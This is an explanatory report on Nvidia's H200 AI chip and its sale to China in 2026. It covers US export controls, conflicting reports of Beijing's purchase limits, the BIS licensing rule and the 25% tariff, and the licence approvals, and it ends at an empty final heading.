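# China's reported limits on company purchases of Nvidia H200 chips in 2026

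## What is the H200, and why did it need permission from two governments?

The H200 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip from the American company Nvidia. Companies install it by the thousand in data centres to build AI models and run them for users. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before the faster Blackwell generation. On 13 January 2026 the US government formally opened the way for sales of the chip to China, after more than three years of controls on chips this powerful. Two days later the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that Beijing was drafting rules on how many such chips Chinese companies could buy. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told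 investors that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

### Training, inference and memory

A computer stores an AI model as a long list of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for these weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights a little, and repeats this for weeks. Inference means using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip can do far more of these calculations at once than an ordinary processor.

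Buyers want chips that calculate quickly. McGuire (2025), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that a chip must also move data in and out quickly, a property called memory bandwidth. Training an AI model requires plenty of both. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that training also requires enough memory to hold the model's intermediate results and the pending corrections to its weights. The biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A limit on how many chips a company may buy can therefore matter as much as a limit on how good they are.

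Inference is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper by two Google researchers, describes this problem and says it has been growing for years. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at one standard kind of calculation rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

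The industry's main remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on software for modelling AI hardware, gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight. To give one user a new token every 50 milliseconds, the hardware must read all 140 GB in that time, a rate of 2.8 terabytes per second (TB/s). In another of the paper's simulations, with a smaller model and a single user, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more processing speed made no difference. This is an extreme case because there is only one user. Operators usually serve many people at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them and processing speed matters more.

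### The H200 among Nvidia's chips

The H200 has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Nvidia. It draws up to 700 watts and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 GB/s. At the 16-bit precision common in training, it performs about 990 trillion calculations per second. Nvidia's table lists 1,979 trillion, but Lenovo, which sells servers containing the chip, lists both figures and specifies that the higher one applies only with "structural sparsity". This technique lets the chip skip part of the work when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern.

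Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023 as an improvement on the H100, its previous best chip. The improvement is nearly all in memory. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the same processing speed as the H200. Both chips use the same processor, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory around it and the H100 has five older ones, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

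Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times faster than the H100 at inference on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights. This is partly because, according to the small print, the H200 handled 32 requests at a time in the test, while the H100 handled 8. Each request needs its own memory for the data the model keeps about the conversation so far. With the weights compressed to one byte each, the model leaves about 10 GB free on an H100 and about 70 GB on an H200, so an H200 can serve more customers at once.

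Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US rules. It is a Hopper chip with much of its processing power removed. It was poor for training but remained useful for inference because it kept high-bandwidth memory. McGuire estimates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, while the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates almost six times. Both also calculate that the H200's processing power is about nine times the US control threshold.

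How far the H200 trails Blackwell depends on the task, and estimates differ. Nvidia has advertised a Blackwell system as 30 times better at inference. The Institute for Progress argues that this figure compares Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst and ignores the difference in price. It estimates that, for the same money, the two perform about equally on many inference tasks, and that Blackwell is up to five times better on the tasks that suit it most. For training, it estimates that a cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster, assuming developers train at 8-bit precision. The H200 would fall much further behind if developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips don't.

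The institute and McGuire both wrote in December 2025 to argue against selling the chip, so they had reason to stress its strength. But the institute also counted the chips in use, and found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. The H200, a Hopper chip, was a generation old but still heavily used for the most advanced AI work.

### American controls, 2022 to 2025

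The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued rules in October 2022 that required a licence to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. According to McGuire, the rules were meant to make it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale.

Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for the Chinese market, and did so again when the rules tightened, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) sets out by date. For the A800 and H800, Nvidia stayed within the rules by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 GB per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole, in part by considering a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. The following month Nvidia announced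 the H20, which had less processing power but kept the fast memory.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing to investors. This time the restriction was based on memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips, both of which the H20 had kept. Officials said they feared that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. People often call this licence requirement a ban, and it worked as one. Nvidia first expected it to cost $5.5 billion, as Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The company eventually wrote off $4.5 billion for stock and orders that it could no longer use.

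In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration changed its policy and said H20 sales could resume. Licences followed in August, along with an unusual expectation that the government would receive 15% or more of the revenue. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, but not Blackwell chips, to approved customers in China. BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026, under which it reviews applications case by case. It had previously presumed it would refuse them, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note on JD Supra.

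### What happened to the H20 in China

Chinese officials hindered sales of the H20 after Washington relented. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. The worry was that someone could track an H20 or switch it off remotely. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the official news agency Xinhua, linked the concern to calls by US lawmakers for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

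The summons had little legal effect. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a commentary that translates the regulator's notice, says a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. It required Nvidia to provide answers and documents but did not prohibit anyone from buying its chips. The pressure on buyers came later and less openly. On 12 August, Bloomberg reported that China was urging companies to avoid the H20. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington technology policy think tank, says the government banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products in September. The Institute for Progress describes a narrower ban, on imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says only that the Chinese government had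 "discouraged" customers from purchasing, importing or using its data-centre products. The accounts agree that China was steering companies away from Nvidia's chips, but differ on how firm the instruction was and which products it covered.

On 15 September a second Chinese agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, published a preliminary finding against Nvidia. The agency enforces competition law, and in 2020 it had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. It now found that Nvidia had broken that condition by offering them degraded chips. Nvidia says US law required it to degrade the chips.

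Nvidia took in about $60 million from the H20 under the August licences, a little over 1% of what it had written off in the spring. Chinese discouragement was only one reason for the low sales. The licences covered only certain products and customers, and they came after months in which buyers had reason to look elsewhere. Still, the episode showed that American permission alone does not produce sales. Washington had also allowed the chip, blocked it and allowed it again within two years. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate over the H200, this history is the Chinese sceptics' best proof that the United States can withdraw access at any time.

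### Two permissions

An H200 bound for China needs two permissions. The first is a US export licence, which allows the seller to ship a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant it under published rules, and the seller must have it before the chip leaves. The second is an import approval from the Chinese authorities, which allows a company to buy the chips and bring them into mainland China.

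China has no single agency equivalent to BIS. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, reportedly approves H200 purchases case by case. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry, including both the companies that want Nvidia's chips and the Chinese chipmakers that compete with Nvidia. Customs officers can hold back a shipment even if its American paperwork is in order, and press reports in early 2026 said they were doing so with the H200. The cyberspace and competition regulators have no formal role in approving purchases, but they can discourage them, as they did with the H20.

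The two permissions also differ in scope. The US rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, so a company headquartered in China needs licensed chips even for a data centre in another country. Chinese customs can stop only chips that arrive at China's border.

Either government can block a sale, and in early 2026 both showed signs of reluctance. In February, Washington granted Nvidia a first licence to sell small amounts of H200s to specific Chinese customers. Nvidia told its shareholders that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China". Beijing had by then let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of the country's largest internet companies, order some 400,000 of the chips, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.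 Further security reviews in Washington were reportedly delaying the exports, according to the same comment.

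## What did Nikkei Asia report in January 2026, and how well was it supported?

On 15 January 2026 Nikkei Asia, an English-language publication of the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei, reported that China's central government was drafting rules on how many advanced AI chips companies could buy from foreign makers such as Nvidia. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The rules would probably regulate the total volume of purchases, so Beijing would allow some sales instead of banning them outright. Reuters summarised the report the same day in a piece that Business Recorder ran as *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). Reuters said that it could not immediately verify the report and that Nvidia declined to comment.

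A day earlier, Reuters had reported that China's customs authorities had told customs agents the H200 could not enter the country, which sounded quite different from Nikkei Asia's account. Four other reports since 7 January had ranged from a temporary pause in orders to approval within the quarter. All of them relied on unnamed sources.

### What Nikkei's sources described

IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* has a longer account of Nikkei's story. According to that account, Beijing might approve the first H200 purchases by the end of January. A company would first have to explain why it needed the chips, and officials would then decide whether it qualified and how many it could buy. Officials had also been meeting large technology groups frequently to learn how they used foreign chips and why Chinese chips could not replace them.

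Officials were still considering a ratio requirement, which would tie a company's purchases of foreign chips to its purchases of Chinese ones. They had also asked companies how interested they were in Blackwell chips, which Washington had not cleared for sale to China. According to IBTimes UK, policymakers wanted to anticipate future demand while avoiding too much reliance on foreign hardware.

*China drafts bill to regulate local purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip* (2026) is a second retelling, from the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. It matches IBTimes UK on the approvals, the need to justify purchases, the ratio and the Blackwell questions, and adds that officials asked mainly about inference. That focus would make sense if they wanted to find work that Chinese chips could already do, since Chinese companies were further along in inference than in training. But MEXC also calls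 the plan a "bill", which suggests legislation, while Reuters' summary mentions only rules and IBTimes UK stresses that Beijing had announced no final policy.

The most important missing detail was the size of the limit, and it was also unclear what the limit would apply to. Reuters' summary first mentions how many chips companies can buy, then describes a limit on the total volume that local companies purchase. TaiwanPlus' *Beijing Reportedly Drafting Rules for Nvidia H200 Chip Imports* describes rules that would decide which companies got the chips and how many. Both could be true if officials meant to set a national total and divide it among buyers, but none of these accounts explains how the two would fit together. They also don't name the agency drafting the rules or say when the rules would take effect.

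None of the January reports cites a published text either. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had not expected one. He said at a trade show in the first week of January that Nvidia would treat purchase orders as the sign of approval rather than wait for a formal announcement from Beijing, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. The lack of a document was therefore weak evidence against Nikkei's story, but it meant that outsiders could check the story only by finding other sources.

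### The reports before it

Nikkei's main claim had been reported about five weeks earlier. On 9 December 2025, the day after President Trump's announcement on the H200, the Financial Times cited two sources in reporting that regulators in Beijing were discussing ways to permit limited access to the chip, according to Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025). The newspaper also reported that buyers would have to justify choosing Nvidia over Huawei's Ascend chips or other Chinese products, according to Carroll's *Nvidia’s chips are back in China?* (2026). That month, the NDRC and MIIT led meetings with technology companies. Officials asked each company how many H200s it needed and promised guidance once they had reviewed the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*.

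On 7 January The Information, an American technology news site, reported that officials had asked some Chinese companies to suspend their plans to buy H200s. The site said the government was still deciding whether to allow the chips and on what terms, and wanted to discourage companies from stockpiling them first. Its two sources also expected Beijing to make companies buy Chinese chips. Carroll, writing for the business site Quartz, noted that the story did not name the companies or make clear how widely the request applied. When Reuters asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the report, a spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that China based its development on its own strengths and was willing to cooperate with all parties.

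Reuters reporting also gives some support to the idea that companies would have to buy a share of Chinese chips. According to a late-January Reuters story reposted on LexisNexis, the agency had earlier reported discussions about making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones.

Bloomberg's report of 8 January was more optimistic. Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) cites an unspecified number of people familiar with the situation, who expected China to approve some imports by the end of March. Local companies would be allowed to buy the H200 for "select commercial use", but officials would bar it from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises for security reasons.

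On 13 January, the day Washington formally cleared the chip, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told some technology companies they would approve H200 purchases only under special circumstances, such as for university research and development laboratories. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the situation and described the message as a hardening of Beijing's position. Officials had told companies to buy the chips only when "necessary" but had not defined the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The Decoder suspects they left it vague so they could loosen the restrictions later. Stocktwits' *China Will Reportedly Allow Import Of Nvidia H200 Chips* adds that the government planned to give more companies the same message at further meetings.

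Also on 13 January, MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that the Chinese authorities were leaning towards blocking purchases by internet and technology companies. *China weighs blocking Nvidia H200 chip purchases on geopolitical tensions* (MLex, 2026) attributes this to tensions over recent US actions involving Venezuela's leadership, a reason none of the other reports gives. It does not describe its sources. The story appeared at 09:55 GMT, before dawn in Washington, so the authorities had probably taken this position before the American rule came out later that day, although they had known of Trump's decision since December.

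Reuters' customs story followed on 14 January. Three people briefed on the matter told the agency that customs authorities had given the instruction that week. Two of them and another source said officials had also summoned technology companies to meetings on 13 January and explicitly told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. One person said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but that this might change. Reuters also reported that officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development, which matches The Information's account.

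Reuters acknowledged gaps in its story, which The Standard ran in full as *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials had given no reasons for the instructions and had not indicated whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. Reuters could not find out whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones, a large gap given that companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. The customs administration, MIIT and the NDRC had not responded to Reuters' questions by publication.

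Specialists were no more certain. Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026), a briefing on Chinese technology policy, treated the question as open on 15 January. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the restriction to 14 January but describes it only as "reportedly" in force and lists the type of measure as "Instrument unclear".

### How much of Nikkei's story had other support

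The general direction of Nikkei's story has good support from other reporting. Some of the details have none.

| Nikkei's claim | Other reporting up to January |
|---|---|
| Beijing would allow some purchases | The Financial Times reported this in December, and Bloomberg Law on 8 January |
| The rules would limit total volume | No other January report mentions a limit on the total |
| Companies would have to justify their need | The Financial Times reported this in December; the instruction to buy only when necessary is similar |
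| First approvals could come by the end of January | Bloomberg Law expected some within the quarter |
| Officials were discussing a ratio to Chinese chips | The Information reported this on 7 January; Reuters also reported talk of a quota, according to LexisNexis |
| Officials asked companies about Blackwell | No other January report mentions this |

The reported timing proved roughly right, since reports of the first approvals followed in late January. But the agreement between the outlets may be weaker evidence than it seems, because all the sources were anonymous and the same people may have talked to more than one outlet. The Information's two stories were not fully independent either, since it lists the same reporter, Qianer Liu, as the author of both. Retellings can also make one report look like two. For example, Stocktwits credits Reuters with the news that China had paused orders,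 but the Reuters story that RTÉ ran credits The Information.

Reuters' customs story has the strongest sourcing, with three people behind each of its two main claims. Nikkei relied on two people for its whole story. Much of what they described took place in meetings between officials and companies, so they may have worked for those companies or heard from people who did. This is a guess, but it would explain why the story describes officials' questions in detail and gives no figure for the limit. People at a company would know what officials had asked them, but might not know what the government had decided.

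### Contradiction, different agencies or stages?

The headlines contradict each other because the reports were about different periods. On 8 January, Bloomberg's sources described a plan to approve H200 imports in the coming weeks. On 14 January, Reuters' sources described an order already in force, with customs refusing the chips. On 15 January, Nikkei's sources described planned rules that would let some in. China could hold chips at the border in January and still intend to admit some later.

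Two disagreements are harder to reconcile. The Information reported on 13 January that officials had been exploring the ratio requirement the week before but had since become stricter. Two days later, Nikkei reported that the requirement was still under discussion. The outlets also differed on who could buy the chips. The Information gave university laboratories as its example, while Bloomberg's sources expected sales for commercial use. The first companies that Beijing reportedly approved, later in January, were Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so the narrower policy either did not last or was never as narrow as the example suggested.

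Customs, the NDRC and MIIT may have wanted different things and sent different messages, but there is little direct evidence of this. MEXC describes the customs guidance as conflicting with other signals from Beijing, and MLex's geopolitical explanation could have come from a different part of the government than talk of protecting Chinese chipmakers. However, customs is the only agency that any of the January reports connects with a particular instruction. Otherwise the reports refer to "officials", "authorities" or the government, and none mentions a dispute between ministries. According to Reuters, the customs order and the meetings with companies came in the same week and carried much the same message, which looks more like coordination.

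The reports are best read as stages of one decision. In December, officials collected estimates of demand and promised guidance. In early January, they asked companies to stop ordering until the government had decided. In the week of 13 January, they made that request stricter, and customs blocked imports of the chip. Some of the reporting supports this reading, since The Information presented its second story as a change from the first and Reuters' source called the measure a ban "for now". A temporary stop would also make sense for a government about to set a limit, because companies could otherwise stockpile chips before the limit applied.

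The stages probably overlapped, though, with officials drafting the rules while the temporary orders were in force. Otherwise, Beijing would have had to harden its position on 13 January and soften it by 15 January. Nikkei's sources probably knew more about the drafting, while Reuters' sources knew more about the orders. Bargaining with Washington could also have affected the tone. The German broadcaster DW (2026) quotes Reva Goujon, a Rhodium Group analyst, as saying that Beijing wanted bigger concessions on technology controls around Trump's visit to China in April. That would have given officials a reason to sound severe in January without committing themselves to a ban.

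The decision also took much longer than Nikkei's timetable suggested. Before the Lunar New Year holiday in February, Beijing reportedly gave the AI company DeepSeek conditional approval to buy H200s, but officials were still finalising the terms, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Moves Closer to NVIDIA H200 Chips*. In July, Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* still described permission as something China planned to give. Companies would have to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That is less than half of the roughly 400,000 reportedly approved in January. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies in both sets of reports, so the January approvals had evidently not settled whether they could buy the chips.

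## On what terms did Washington allow the sales?

Washington, unlike Beijing, published its terms. The export rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the day of Nikkei Asia's report. On 14 January, President Trump signed a proclamation that added a 25% tariff.

### From presumed refusal to case-by-case review

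The old "presumption of denial" required applicants to persuade officials not to refuse, whereas case-by-case review has no default answer. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and only if the exporter supplies a list of certifications. Without them, the presumption of denial still applies. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) highlights that the presumption also still applies to chips shipped to China from a third country or transferred within China. The easier review doesn't cover Chinese companies' sites abroad either, so Alibaba would have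 a better chance of a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia.

The chip's total processing performance, a score BIS uses to compare AI chips, must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 GB/s.

### Total processing performance

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. The H200, for example, does about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying speed by precision. The legal definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

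TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Their advertised speeds already include this doubling, so the score is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip gets different scores at different precisions, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes speeds that depend on structural sparsity, the technique of skipping zeros.

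Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 8-bit precision, but this figure assumes sparsity. The speed without it is half that, 1,979 trillion, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a chip research firm's product page, confirms. The calculation is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit speed, about 990 trillion, gives almost the same score. The H200's score is therefore about a quarter below the limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s is also about a quarter below the bandwidth limit.

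The H200's TPP is still far above the level at which controls begin. BIS controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 has 3.3 times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area, and the H200 has nearly ten times that. McGuire and the Institute for Progress probably meant the lower threshold when they put the chip at about nine times the control threshold.

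The 21,000 limit makes more sense for the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the MI325X's speed as 1,300 trillion operations per second. At 16-bit precision that makes a TPP of 20,800, 1% under the limit. BIS gives both chips as examples of what the rule covers, so it probably set the limit high enough to include the faster one, the MI325X.

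### What the exporter has to certify

The most important certification for the number of chips caps exports in proportion to American sales. For each model, the combined TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may be no more than 50% of the combined TPP of those shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The American total covers the period from the model's first commercial shipments to the date of the application. Since chips of the same model have the same TPP, the rule allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped to American customers for domestic use.

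*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the ceiling would allow about 890,000 chips. The figure is rough because it assumes that American customers bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs combined in a year, while the rule counts each model separately, starting from its launch.

As Tom's Hardware points out, the ceiling also effectively rules out chips made only for China, such as the H20, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero.

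The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order beyond normal waiting times. This applies to orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including Blackwell. It must certify, too, that making the chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. Tom's Hardware considers this priority for American supply the main constraint in the rule. Exporters can meet it more easily with chips already in stock than with new production.

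Before export, a laboratory headquartered in the United States and with no financial stake in the deal must test every shipment in the country. It may test a sample of each batch. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds don't exceed what the exporter described in its application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it lose the easier review until they find another. The press release describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists only technical specifications.

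The remaining certifications concern who uses the chips:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Barred users may not have remote access either.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers, and the exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.
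- If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The last of these is unusual because it restricts what people make with the chips as well as the chips themselves. It is hard to enforce because someone can copy a model's weights like any other file. BIS also gets much of its information about a buyer from the exporter, which wants to make the sale, and from the buyer itself. The rule commits BIS to routinely checking relevant parts of the certifications but does not specify how. IAPS concludes that controlling who uses the chips, and for what, is not feasible.

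One reported case suggests that the checks were weak. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, BIS cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble servers containing H200s, although the company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. A site visit would have revealed the empty office, though an empty office doesn't prove wrongdoing.

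### The 25% charge

When Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he said the government would receive 25% in return, which a law firm's note on JD Supra describes as a fee. The charge appears as an import tariff in the White House's proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), and not in the BIS rule.

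The United States can use an import tariff to charge for these exports because the chips must enter the country for testing before they go to China. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips largely in Taiwan, and the tariff is due when an H200 bound for China arrives in the United States. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies and several other uses, but none of these exemptions covers a chip bound for China. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim on goods they export again. According to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a note by the law firm White & Case, the tariff therefore applies to a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the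 H200 and MI325X among them.

This roundabout design was probably chosen for legal reasons. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers, forbids fees for licence applications. An import tariff avoids both prohibitions, at least in form. The proclamation gives a different reason, that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. It invokes section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Its main text never mentions China. The stated reason fits the H200 poorly, because the tariff spares chips that stay in the country and falls on those that leave it. An opponent could argue that it is a disguised export tax.

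On a chip priced at $27,000, the tariff comes to $6,750. If the buyer paid all of it, each chip would cost $33,750, and 75,000 chips would cost an extra $506 million. The actual amount could be lower, because the tariff applies to the chip's declared value at the border, which may be less than the final price. Nvidia could also pay some or all of the tariff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, describes the arrangement as a 25% cut of Nvidia's H200 sales. If that cut came out of the $27,000, Nvidia would keep $20,250.

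### Limits per buyer and the licences granted

The rule sets no limit for individual buyers, but in early March officials were considering a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AMD's MI325 chips would count towards the same cap.

Licensing records that became public in November suggest that BIS adopted some version of this limit. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release them, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announces. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed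 for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, so BIS had approved about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists nine of the approvals, which went to seven corporate groups:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
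| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

Seven of the nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, probably not by coincidence. But ByteDance and Tencent each received 150,000 in total, twice the limit Bloomberg's sources had described. Officials must have either dropped the idea of counting AMD's chips towards the same limit or treated the subsidiaries as separate buyers. The table accounts for 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for buyers that EconoTimes does not name.

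By these figures, Washington was sometimes stricter than Beijing. By May, the American licences listed for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent covered only 225,000 Nvidia chips, while Beijing had reportedly let them order about 400,000 in January. Beijing's limit became the tighter one, at least on paper, with the plan reported in July for a total that might be below 200,000.

The committee objected to some of the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story. BIS's rule bars military users under the bureau's separate definitions and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so BIS did not necessarily break it by approving these buyers. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after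 BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales, but the committee's announcement does not make clear whether BIS agreed.

A licence permits a sale but does not show that one took place. EconoTimes notes that the records mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that licences were reaching more buyers in July while deliveries remained negligible. Kessler told Congress the same month that very few chips had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

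### Did BIS rush the licences?

On 19 November, the day Mast released the records, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff "in recent months" to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said that in some cases Kessler had told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments, according to Stanciuc's summary. The rule gives "reviewing agencies" a part in deciding each application but does not specify what happens when they disagree with BIS. Overriding them would therefore not necessarily violate the rule, but it would weaken one of the few outside checks on applications.

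The committee's records can't settle the matter because they stop on 11 May, and The Information's sources were apparently describing a later period. The records show that BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, but officials can cut the quantities and still rush the checks on a buyer.

A BIS spokesperson responded to the committee's release the next day, saying that the Commerce Department had a long record of informing Congress about H200 licences, "including both approvals and rejections", and that the January rule imposed significant additional security requirements on applicants. In the statement as Broadband Breakfast quotes it, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the allegations that Kessler put pressure on staff or overrode other departments. An Nvidia spokesperson said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions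 and limited volumes.

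## How firm were the orders for more than two million chips?

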